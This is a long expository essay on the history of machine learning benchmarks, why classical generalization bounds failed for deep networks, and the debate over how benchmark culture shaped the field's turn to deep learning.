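Many of the datasets were too small to support fine comparisons. The most popular one contains measurements of 150 irises from three species, most of which the botanist Edgar Anderson collected in a single day. If a researcher holds out 50 flowers for testing, the Hoeffding margin is 19 percentage points, while two algorithms that score 92% and 96% differ by only two flowers.

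MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was much larger, and its creators meant it as a benchmark from the start. LeCun kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website. In February 1999, the error rates listed ran from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks, with a support vector machine at 0.8%. The test set had 10,000 digits, so the gap between 12% and 0.7% was far too large to be luck. The gap between 0.7% and 0.8% was only ten digits. Hoeffding's margin is too wide when mistakes are this rare, but even a calculation designed for rare mistakes gives a margin of about 0.2 points either way, which is larger than that gap. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation if the better system classified correctly every digit the other did and ten more, but the leaderboard listed only overall error rates, so readers couldn't check this.

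Support vector machines did about as well as neural networks on digits like these, and *Datasets* gives this as one reason interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s. The scores were accurate, but researchers had taken them as evidence about tasks nobody had tested yet.

### Explanations and bake-offs

Langley's 1988 editorial *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* did much to encourage testing, but it called for more than scores. It proposed experiments like those of physics or psychology, in which a researcher changes one condition at a time and observes the effect. A researcher could remove a component from a learning system, as a neuroscientist studies an animal with part of its brain missing, and see whether performance falls. Another experiment was to generate artificial data with more and more wrong labels and plot how quickly each method deteriorates. Langley expected the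 most interesting results to be interactions, where one method outperforms another in one environment but does worse in a different one.

Real datasets do little to show why a method works, because researchers can't vary their noise or complexity independently. Langley valued them as evidence that a method works in more than one domain, but considered artificial data essential for finding out why. In a workshop paper the same year, Kibler and Langley repeated the editorial's standard that experiments are worthwhile "only to the extent that they illuminate the nature of learning mechanisms" and why they succeed or fail.

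Eighteen years later, Drummond complained in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that the field had ignored most of this advice and kept only the comparison of scores. In the typical experiment, known as a bake-off, a researcher ran a new algorithm and an old one on some UCI datasets, applied a statistical test to the difference in accuracy, and declared a winner. Langley had thought that machine learning would seldom need statistical tests, since experimenters control both the algorithm and, with artificial data, the environment. By 2006, a paper often needed a statistical test to get into a major conference.

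Drummond objected that these tests show much less than readers suppose. With enough data, almost any difference between two algorithms becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter. The comparison could also be unfair, because authors often tuned their own algorithm carefully but ran the rival on its default settings. Drummond wanted papers to report confidence intervals, which would at least show when a gain was small.

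The datasets could also misrepresent how common each kind of example is in practice. In one UCI dataset, the task is to find splice sites, places where cells cut and rejoin genetic material. Half the examples are real sites, but actual DNA sequences have roughly one real site for every 20 non-sites. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of the examples of each kind. On the benchmark, 95% of the sites it reports are real. On sequences with the natural ratio, about half of its reports would be false alarms, and its accuracy would be slightly lower than that of a program that never reported a site.

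The field also tended to neglect what it couldn't score. Early researchers cared a great deal about whether people could understand a learned rule. Drummond thought interest in this had declined at least partly because nobody knew how to measure understanding.

Drummond also helped make a good case for testing. *Warning*, which he wrote with Japkowicz, argues the question in two opposing voices. The voice in favor points out that clever ideas about how people perform a task often make poor programs, and that in language processing, brute-force statistics had beaten methods modeled on human thought. It argues that without rigorous tests, researchers would waste years on attractive ideas that don't work. It also doubts that an algorithm that does well on 30 varied datasets could merely be fitted to all of them.

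The history of speech recognition supports the defenders on one point, since scores guided decades of progress without the explanations Langley wanted. But an engineer who wants to use a method on a new problem needs to know when it will fail, and a table of wins on old datasets is little help in predicting this. Langley's experiments were meant to supply that knowledge, and bake-offs replaced them without supplying it.

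### A million-dollar leaderboard

In October 2006 the DVD rental company Netflix revived the practice of having a referee score entries on a secret test set. It offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' movie ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Contestants received about 100 million ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, from 480,189 subscribers. Netflix withheld about three million more. It used half of them for a public leaderboard and the other half to determine the winner, so that tuning a system to the leaderboard would not be enough to win.

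Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions. The contest changed researchers' minds about matrix factorization, a technique that gives each subscriber and each movie a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Researchers had proposed it for movie recommendations in 1998, but it wasn't clear until the leaderboard results that it beat the simpler method of looking for subscribers with similar tastes.

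The winning team reached the 10% target in June 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, reducing the typical error from about 0.95 stars to 0.86. Orr and Kang recount that Netflix never put the full system into use, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work. Netflix had also launched streaming in 2007 and could now see what people watched and when they stopped. The contest had correctly measured the teams' progress in predicting star ratings, but those predictions now mattered less to the company.

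### ImageNet and the 2012 result

ImageNet applied the same format to photographs, on a much larger scale. Its creators collected images from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, and about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked whether each image matched its intended category. From 2010 to 2017 an annual competition used a subset with 1,000 categories. These were an odd sample of the visible world, with more than 100 breeds of dog and only three kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Dog breeds were useful because researchers at the time wanted to make progress on telling apart many similar categories.

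A system could make five guesses for each image, and it counted as an error if none was right. The winning error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a deep neural network now known as AlexNet. Their best entry averaged the predictions of several such networks, two of which they had first trained on a larger release of ImageNet, and had an error rate of 15.3%. Using only the competition's training images, they got 16.4%. The runner-up, which used image features designed by hand, had 26.2%.

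With 100,000 test images, the Hoeffding margin for a single system is about 0.4 points. Even without the extra training images, the team led by almost 10 points, which is too much to attribute to luck after any plausible allowance for the number of entrants. The organizers had scored every entry on the same test images with the same metric, so skeptics of neural networks couldn't attribute the lead to an easier test. Within a few years, most of computer vision had switched to deep networks.

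The Toronto team did run one experiment of the kind Langley had recommended. They found that removing any of the network's middle layers raised its error rate by about two percentage points when it was allowed only one guess per image. This was evidence that depth helped, but it did not explain why the network worked on new images. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable weights and only 1.2 million training images, and classical theory gave no reason to expect that such a flexible model's success on the training images would carry over to new ones.

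## Why the classical bounds failed for deep networks

AlexNet was far too large for the classical bounds to be informative. For a hypothesis class with VC dimension d and n training examples, the standard bound limits the gap between true error and training error to roughly

√(d/n)

ignoring constants. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least of the order of its number of weights, so 60 million is a reasonable value for d. With 1.2 million training images, √(d/n) is √50, or about 7. The theorem therefore guarantees that AlexNet's true error is at most about 700 percentage points above its training error. No error rate exceeds 100%, so the bound is vacuous. To bring the gap down to 5 points, the Toronto team would have needed 24 billion images, 20,000 times as many as it had.

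The problem predates AlexNet. LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 trainable weights, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, and MNIST has 60,000 training digits. The same formula gives a gap of 100 points, but the network misread about 1% of the test digits.

Researchers in the debate that followed did not dispute the theorems, since AlexNet's 15% error rate is consistent with a bound of 700%. Some thought the bounds were just too loose, in which case better mathematics might tighten them. Others thought the field was asking the wrong question, because the bounds cover every function a network could represent, while users care only about the one that training finds.

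### Early signs

Researchers had noticed by 1990 that neural networks could do better than the bounds. *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* describes experiments with networks trained on simple functions. According to the VC bound, the error should shrink at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of examples, so doubling the data should at least halve it. The error shrank exponentially in some of the experiments and in proportion to 1/m in others.

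A follow-up, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, tested whether a gap just above zero error could be the reason. Suppose every function the network can represent is either perfect or wrong at least 10% of the time. Each imperfect function then fits all m random examples with probability at most 0.9ᵐ, which shrinks exponentially as m grows. The VC bound has to allow for functions that are only slightly wrong, which take many more examples to rule out.

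In 1995 Vapnik made two bets about neural networks with Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical explanation, including bounds, of why big networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, on the condition that he would also win if he found the explanation himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would still be using such networks. Hinton recounts the bets in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture on the standard method for training neural networks, and concludes that both men were wrong. In Hinton's view, slow computers and small datasets had held the networks back, not the lack of a theory.

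### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) brought the problem to wide attention with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took standard image datasets and replaced every training label with a random one, so one picture of a truck might be labeled "frog" and another "ship". They then trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings they had used for the real ones. Because the random labels had no relation to the images, the researchers expected training to fail or at least slow down a great deal.

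A network with about 1.65 million weights learned every random label on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95% of 1.28 million random labels, each drawn from 1,000 categories, even though nobody had adjusted its settings for the new task. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

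| Dataset and labels | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

With random labels, the test results were no better than guessing. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks learned whatever pattern remained and memorized the rest. They still fitted every label, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

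Zhang and colleagues produced the results in the table with regularization turned off. Regularization techniques discourage overfitting. They include weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. These techniques help networks generalize, but they don't fully explain why networks do. On ImageNet with true labels, turning on all the techniques raised test accuracy from 60% to 78%, but 60% is already far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With weight decay and dropout on, the network still learned 91% of the random labels. The one exception was a small version of AlexNet, which could not fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when weight decay was on.

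Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can memorize any labels on n examples, each described by d numbers. The first d weights combine each example into a single number, chosen so that no two examples get the same one. The examples are sorted by this number, and each of n hidden units switches on just before one of them and stays on for the rest. Only the first unit is active for the first example, so its output weight can be set to give the right answer there. The second example activates two units, and the second unit's output weight can correct any error the first leaves. Repeating this step fits all n examples. For CIFAR-10, about 102,000 weights would be enough, a sixteenth of what the network in the experiment had.

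### What the experiment rules out

The case against VC bounds can be set out in four steps.

1. A valid bound holds, with high probability, whenever its assumptions are true.
2. The VC bound assumes only independent sampling from one fixed distribution, and images with random labels satisfy this as well as images with true ones.
3. On random labels, the CIFAR-10 network had a training error of zero and a true error of about 90%, so a valid bound must allow a gap of about 90 points.
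4. The VC dimension depends only on which functions the network can represent, and these were the same for both sets of labels.

The VC bound must therefore also allow a gap of about 90 points on the true labels, where the actual gap was 14, and improving the constants cannot change this.

The argument extends to a more refined measure called Rademacher complexity, which takes the actual training images into account. For a class H and images x₁ to xₙ, it is

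E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the flip of a fair coin, and h(xᵢ) is the model's answer, on a scale from −1 to +1. This is the average success of the class at fitting coin flips, which is nearly what Zhang and colleagues tested. Since their networks fitted random labels perfectly, they expected the value to be close to 1, its maximum, which gives a useless bound. Another approach, uniform stability, measures how much a trained model can change when someone replaces one training example. It takes no account of the labels either, so it has the same problem.

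The argument need not apply to a measure that depends on the labels or on the trained weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and the training algorithm may tend to find ones that generalize, an effect called implicit regularization. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this effect with linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If such a model has more weights than examples, many solutions fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If the weights start at zero, it finds the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

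A closely related method fitted the MNIST training digits exactly and misclassified only 1.2% of the test digits. A small norm could not fully explain this accuracy, because when Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell by half.

### Bounds restricted to what training finds

Theorists responded with bounds that covered only the networks training was likely to produce, such as those whose weights had stayed close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several of these bounds grew with the size of the training set, whereas the older VC bound shrinks. They trained five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data, updating the weights after each example. With ten times as much data, the test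 error fell by more than 60%, but the bounds became almost five times larger. The weights moved further from their starting values as the dataset grew, and the bounds increased with that distance. This problem was less severe when each update used more examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) suspected that the problem was uniform convergence, the method behind all these bounds, which requires measured and true error to be close for every model in a class at once. To test this, they built a case simple enough to analyze completely. Each example has a short signal that reveals its label, followed by D random numbers unrelated to the label. D is much larger than m, the number of training examples. Training is a single step that sets the weights to the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1).

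To classify an example, the model multiplies each entry of the example by the corresponding weight, adds the products and checks the sign. The signal always contributes 4 toward the correct answer. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 more, because the weights include a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the noise can shift the sum in either direction, typically by about 32√(m/D). If D is a thousand times m, this shift is about 1, which rarely outweighs the signal, so the model classifies nearly all new examples correctly.

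Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, while keeping the signals and labels, makes the copied noise contribute −32. The total is then about −28, and the model gets every example wrong. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so this reversed dataset was as likely to be collected as the original.

A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction δ of possible datasets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every model. Each model fails on a different reversed dataset, and together these datasets are too common to exclude. So the bound has to cover a model whose true error is almost zero but whose measured error on some dataset is 100%. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the bound must then be close to 100%, even if the class contains only models that are almost perfect on new data.

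They found the same pattern in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with a radius of 1 and the other 1.1. Its test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. They conjectured that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training data. These irregularities rarely affect new examples but are enough to make uniform convergence fail.

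The "may" in the paper's title is appropriate because the proofs cover constructed examples and don't rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay. The proofs also apply only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far measured error can lie from true error in either direction. A user only needs a limit on how far true error can exceed measured error. In the reversed dataset, measured error is higher than true error, so the proof would not apply to a truly one-sided bound. Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided, and showed that even the PAC-Bayesian bounds, which look one-sided, fail in their examples.

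### Double descent

The classical view was also wrong about how error changes with model size. Statisticians divide a model's error into bias, which is high when the model is too simple to capture the pattern, and variance, which is high when its predictions depend too much on the particular training sample. Enlarging a model usually reduces bias and increases variance, so test error should fall and then rise, in a U shape. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat applied this analysis to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* and concluded that the networks of the day were largely inadequate. Textbooks warned that a model with no training error would probably do badly on new data.

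Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the U was only the first part of the curve. They trained a simple kind of two-layer network on 10,000 MNIST digits and varied the number of features it computed from each image. Training adjusted only how much weight each feature received. As they added features, the test error fell and then rose, as expected, until the model was useless at 10,000 features, the point where it could first fit the training data exactly. With more features the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

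With just enough features to fit the data, there is essentially one exact fit, and it usually requires very large weights that make the model's predictions swing wildly between training points. With more features, many exact fits exist, and the training method finds the one with the smallest norm, which tends to be smoother. Belkin and colleagues showed this by fitting curves to ten points. A model with 40 features fit all ten with a norm of about 695, while one with 4,000 features did so with a norm of about 159 and a visibly smoother curve.

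They saw a similar curve in an ordinary two-layer network trained on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. Its error peaked at about 40,000 weights, the number of examples multiplied by the ten possible answers. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also showed the pattern. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces related findings back to 1989.

It is less clear whether double descent explains AlexNet. By the same multiplication, a network might need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, and Belkin and colleagues noted that many ImageNet networks were smaller than this and might still be on the classical part of the curve. But Zhang and colleagues' network memorized 95% of randomly assigned ImageNet labels with far fewer than a billion weights. Getting the top answer right is easier than matching every output exactly, so the peak may come at fewer weights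 when only the top answer has to be right.

### Measures that track generalization

Past the peak, adding weights improves a network but loosens its VC bound. A loose bound might still be useful if it correctly ranked networks by how well they generalize. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether any complexity measure did this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 image networks, varying seven choices such as depth, width and dropout, and stopped training each one at about the same training loss. They then compared each network's gap between training and test accuracy with its scores on 40 measures.

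They scored each measure by rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts the networks in exactly the right order, 0 if it is uninformative and −1 if it reverses the order. VC dimension scored −0.25 overall and −0.91 among networks that differed only in depth, because the deeper ones nearly always generalized better. A measure from a newer family of bounds, which multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, did even worse overall. It scored −0.54, which means it ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly.

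The best results came from measures of sharpness, which reflect how far a network's weights can shift before it makes many mistakes on the training data. Networks that tolerated larger shifts tended to generalize better. One version scored 0.48, which means it put about 74% of pairs in the right order. This is useful evidence about what matters for generalization, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular network will generalize well.

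Even that success was uneven across experimental settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the same collection, looking at individual settings instead of averages. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting. *Position* (2025) still described many generalization measures as fragile. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) concluded that researchers understood the problem much better but still had no satisfactory explanation of why deep networks generalize.

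### Worst cases and actual data

The success of deep networks can seem to contradict Blumer and colleagues' theorem, which ties learnability to VC dimension. The LessWrong forum post *the paper that killed deep learning theory* calls this an existential crisis for learning theory. It argues that if the VC results were tight, no network with even 100,000 weights should be able to do anything useful on new data.

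This is true only for the worst case. If a class is too rich for the available data, every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution of examples. The theorem doesn't imply that photographs of dogs and trucks follow such a distribution. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), points out that an algorithm can generalize well on simple distributions even when the problem as a whole is not learnable in the strict sense.

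This is the best argument that classical theorists asked the wrong question about deep networks. They asked how much data a learner needs to generalize well on any distribution, and for a network with millions of weights the answer is more data than anyone has. An engineer wants to know how well one training method will work on one kind of data. Answering that requires some knowledge of the method or the data, as Buntine argued about the steel plant in 1989.

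Held-out data can show how well a network performs on new examples without any theory of why it works, as it did for AlexNet. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) used validation data, which is also held out from training, to give numerically tight guarantees. Only bounds computed from training data failed, and that failure was not permanent. In 2017, as Jiang and colleagues later acknowledged, Dziugaite and Roy computed a non-vacuous bound for a neural network. Researchers have since done the same for much larger models, and Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that deep learning was never as mysterious as it had seemed.

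## How funding, peer review and industry favoured benchmarks

By 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy computed their non-vacuous bound, the major machine learning conferences had long stopped expecting such theorems. Koch and Peterson explain the change by looking at who funded research, who reviewed it and who employed the researchers. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA program managers, early journal editors and scientists at large technology firms, and compared the interviews with archives and a count of published papers.

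### Judging research by many values or by one

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways a science decides what counts as progress. In organic evaluation, scientists judge work on many qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity, novelty, cost and power to explain. A few reviewers decide whether to publish it, and over the following years other scientists build on it, correct it or ignore it. Nobody runs this process or knows how long it will take. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one measure, or very few, and standardizes the test to get a quick answer. Most sciences use both. A theory about how bacteria behave may take years to win acceptance, but doctors want to find out quickly and clearly whether a treatment based on it works.

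Before the late 1980s, AI had little effective evaluation of either kind. One of DARPA's early computing directors had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" The agency gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for three decades it sent a few leading universities millions of dollars a year with few conditions. By the 1980s its program managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. According to a history DARPA commissioned, managers looked for nervous speakers and watched how other grantees reacted. Then expert systems, programs built from hand-written if-then rules, fell far short of their promoters' claims, and funding collapsed. DARPA's speech competitions gave the agency a numerical measure of the results of its funding.

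### How scores and scale reinforced each other

For the next 25 years, researchers used other standards alongside benchmarks. Langley, as the first editor of *Machine Learning*, asked authors for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Valiant's theory favored methods that needed little data and computing time, and Vapnik's favored simple ones. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular for a time, partly because the limited data and computers of the time kept them fairly close in accuracy.

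Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose one method reaches 85% accuracy with 1,000 examples and 90% with 100,000, while a rival reaches 60% and 93%. A learning curve shows that the first method is much better with little data, but a table of scores on the full dataset shows only that the rival wins by three points. Koch and Peterson report that such tables have largely replaced learning curves, which gives researchers less reason to develop methods that learn from little data. They give examples of this change but do not measure it. Their counts of papers track which methods researchers wrote about, not how they presented results.

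In Koch and Peterson's account, benchmarks and large networks began to reinforce each other after AlexNet. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and researchers found that they could reliably improve it with bigger networks, more data and more computing power. Nobody could interpret such networks, and the classical bounds for them were vacuous, so reviewers had little besides the score to judge them by. As scores came to matter more, scale did too. Researchers also had less reason to try anything else, because if a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to improve the current record holder slightly.

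According to the subtitle of their 2024 paper, benchmarking "set the stage" for deep learning. The later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis in which deep learning also helped benchmarking to dominate, because opaque models are hard to judge in other ways. The later account fits the dates better, since the field had used benchmarks for 25 years before it converged on one method.

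To trace that convergence, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published from 1993 to 2018, for keywords associated with five families of methods. They then estimated how quickly new papers on each family appeared. The rate for neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while the rates for the other families stayed roughly flat. In a growing field, a flat rate means a shrinking share. If researchers publish 100 papers a year on a method while the field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 5,000, the method's share falls from 10% to 2%.

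### Technology firms take over the agenda

Scaling required more data and computing power than most universities had. Google founded its Google Brain laboratory in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start its own laboratory. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Ken Church, who had directed language research at the Chinese firm Baidu, told them that "NIST no longer matters." A senior scientist at Apple described adding data and computation as the path of least resistance, since it guaranteed some improvement in benchmark scores, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

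A small group of institutions also supplied many of the datasets used as tests. In an interview with AIhub, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch described a study of dataset use in about 130 research communities. About 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use, and since 2015 the communities had been concentrating on fewer datasets. Koch suggested that researchers sometimes pass over a more suitable dataset because a paper needs a widely recognized one to seem legitimate. Koch stressed that the study measured the risk of distorted progress and did not show that any distortion had occurred.

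Companies now also use benchmark scores to promote products. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that companies highlight when they release new models. Many of the benchmarks' creators claim to measure general knowledge or reasoning, but the questions are mostly about science and mathematics, and the creators pay little attention to construct validity (whether a test measures what it is said to measure). The paper concludes that these benchmarks serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. In DARPA's competitions the sponsor chose the test, whereas a company announcing its own model can choose which results to emphasize.

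### The "alchemy" dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper on making kernel methods, such as support vector machines, practical for large datasets. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi recalled the "rigor police" who had kept him and Recht honest in 2007. He said machine learning had since "become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists also made useful discoveries, but by trial and error, and they could not explain them.

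Rahimi and Recht set out part of their technical complaint in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). Researchers adjust a network's design until the usual training algorithm, gradient descent, can fit it. An algorithm that reduces training error faster can then produce a network that does worse on test data. This makes it hard to tell whether a good score comes from the network's design, the training algorithm or the way researchers fitted one to the other. The speech had also included examples of instability. In some, changing the order in which the computer added up numbers led training to a very different solution. Rahimi and Recht conceded that another example was an ordinary software bug, in which rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and made the program divide by zero.

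LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. Engineers built telescopes before physicists had a theory of optics, and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. LeCun argued that theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only after it becomes important in practice. In LeCun's account, the field abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, in favor of methods with proofs, because nothing guaranteed that training would converge on a good solution. LeCun said that restricting research to methods theorists can analyze is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

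Koch and Peterson go too far in reading LeCun's reply as questioning the value of theory altogether. He wrote that understanding is a good thing, and he was organizing a workshop to interest mathematicians in deep learning. Rahimi and Recht wanted controlled experiments like those of physics more than they wanted theorems. In their addendum, they defined rigor as first of all "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories," and complained that empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi described the problem as one of teaching. Experts like LeCun had built good intuitions by running many experiments, but newcomers saw only complete systems that worked as if by magic.

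LeCun disagreed with Rahimi and Recht about how far to trust a method that nobody can explain. LeCun thought that good results in many situations were reason enough to use one. Rahimi and Recht called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but that AI had become too important to society to develop that way. In 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues recommended removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked, much as Langley had thirty years earlier.

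The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares alchemy to cryptography before the work of Shannon, Diffie and Hellman. The comparison supports each side in part, because people used ciphers long before they had a theory of them, as LeCun would expect, but the field changed greatly once it had one. Many deep learning researchers came to accept Rahimi's description. Koch and Peterson quote a paper by Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Shazeer offers no explanation of why the designs he tested seem to work, and attributes their success to "divine benevolence."

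### What the field gained and lost

Koch told AIhub that perhaps five graduate students can judge a given paper in detail, while a score makes its contribution clear to everyone. Researchers could post a result online and have others take it seriously before reviewers had approved it or theorists had agreed on what it meant. Koch and Peterson think this did much to speed up the field. They also think the field's success challenges the belief that science needs researchers who are free to set their own goals. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the criticism that benchmarks give big technology companies an advantage, but says benchmarks have undeniably driven progress.

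A method can succeed on a benchmark without improving scientific understanding. Every two years, biologists hold a competition to predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins, scoring the predictions against structures measured in the laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved this task, and its predictions could be very useful for developing drugs. But Koch and Peterson note that it brought biologists no closer to understanding how a protein folds.

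Other critics doubt many of the reported gains. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, repeat Drummond's complaint that authors' comparisons usually favor their own new method. Positive results are easier to publish, which encourages "SOTA-hacking," or arranging a comparison so that the new method reaches the state of the art. Herrmann and colleagues cite a neutral study of methods for predicting survival times, in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could take almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the metric and how the researchers combined the results. In another study, a standard older type of neural network outperformed newer ones when properly tuned. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 surveys from across machine learning and found similar complaints in many subfields. Researchers exposed many of these false gains by running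 fairer comparisons, so the findings also support better benchmarking.

The pressure for benchmark scores affects which papers researchers write. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) lists theory, understanding through rigorous experiments, and accurate working systems as legitimate aims for a paper. Nakkiran and Belkin argued that experiments aimed at understanding have the weakest standing, a view Herrmann and colleagues later endorsed. Reviewers of such experiments often ask for a performance improvement or a theoretical justification.

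### Would deep learning have won anyway?

A University of Chicago page on Koch's research calls the move from peer review to benchmarking "pivotal" in the field's narrowing to deep learning. The interviews make this plausible, especially when industry scientists describe scaling as the safe choice. But many kinds of methods flourished during the first 25 years of benchmarking, so benchmarks alone don't produce a monoculture. Koch and Peterson agree that the monoculture also required graphics processors, huge datasets and rich companies. Those might have been enough on their own. Researchers would have noticed AlexNet's large lead in the 2012 competition under any system that gave real weight to accuracy. Companies that wanted working products also had reason to fund more such work, whatever reviewers thought.

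The publication counts include only published papers, so they don't show whether reviewers rejected good work on other methods or researchers stopped submitting it because deep networks worked better. Comparing accepted and rejected papers would be more informative.

NIPS accepted at least one famous paper that had no record score. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount that the 2014 paper introducing generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing images, did not claim that its samples were better than those of existing methods. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough.

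People in the debate give opposite explanations for the decline of neural networks in the 1990s. LeCun blames a preference for proofs, while Lotfi and colleagues blame benchmarks, on which support vector machines appeared stronger. On MNIST, at least, neural networks did about as well as support vector machines, so their scores were no reason to abandon them. Koch and Peterson attribute the shift largely to the difficulty of training neural networks, and say that support vector machines attracted researchers because they performed well and came with guarantees. So LeCun is probably at least partly right, and valuing theory as well as accuracy did not stop researchers from turning away from neural networks.

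Cristianini's *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* explains AI's broader turn to data-driven methods through the success stories that a community adopts. Researchers learn from these stories which questions to ask and what a good answer looks like. AlexNet's victory was one such story, and because it was also a benchmark result, this account overlaps with Koch and Peterson's.

On this evidence, benchmarking probably made researchers converge on deep learning faster and more completely, but nobody has shown that they would not have converged without it. Lotfi and colleagues, strong critics of benchmark culture, acknowledge that the structure of the industry, the cost of computing and the effectiveness of the methods also narrowed research.

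### Proposals for plural evaluation

Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to rank submissions in several ways, for example once by novelty and once by benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list. Suppose one paper gets 9 out of 10 for novelty and 4 for performance, and another gets 7 for both. The first paper ranks lower on average, with 6.5 against 7, but higher on novelty. They would also choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit, because hurried reviewers tend to rely on the same easily checked signals, such as benchmark scores. Finally, they would protect unfashionable lines of research for a limited time, with a later review of what came of them.

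They concede that nobody can reliably tell a neglected good idea from one that deserves neglect, and that nobody can observe lost discoveries. They compare their case to the case for preserving species without knowing which will prove essential. The argument is more persuasive for work on AI safety than for image recognition. A photograph of a bird has a correct label before anyone tests a system on it, but people disagree about what counts as safe or aligned behavior, and nobody has established that scores on current safety tests track it.

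NeurIPS has taken a modest step towards judging different kinds of papers by different standards. For its 2026 conference, it asked authors to label each submission as general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results, and gave reviewers separate guidelines for the different types (NeurIPS, 2026). However, it expected most papers to be general and set a high bar for new concepts and negative results. NeurIPS also selected 88 papers already reviewed by journals to be presented at the 2026 conference, including 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which emphasizes technical correctness and does not require a benchmark gain.

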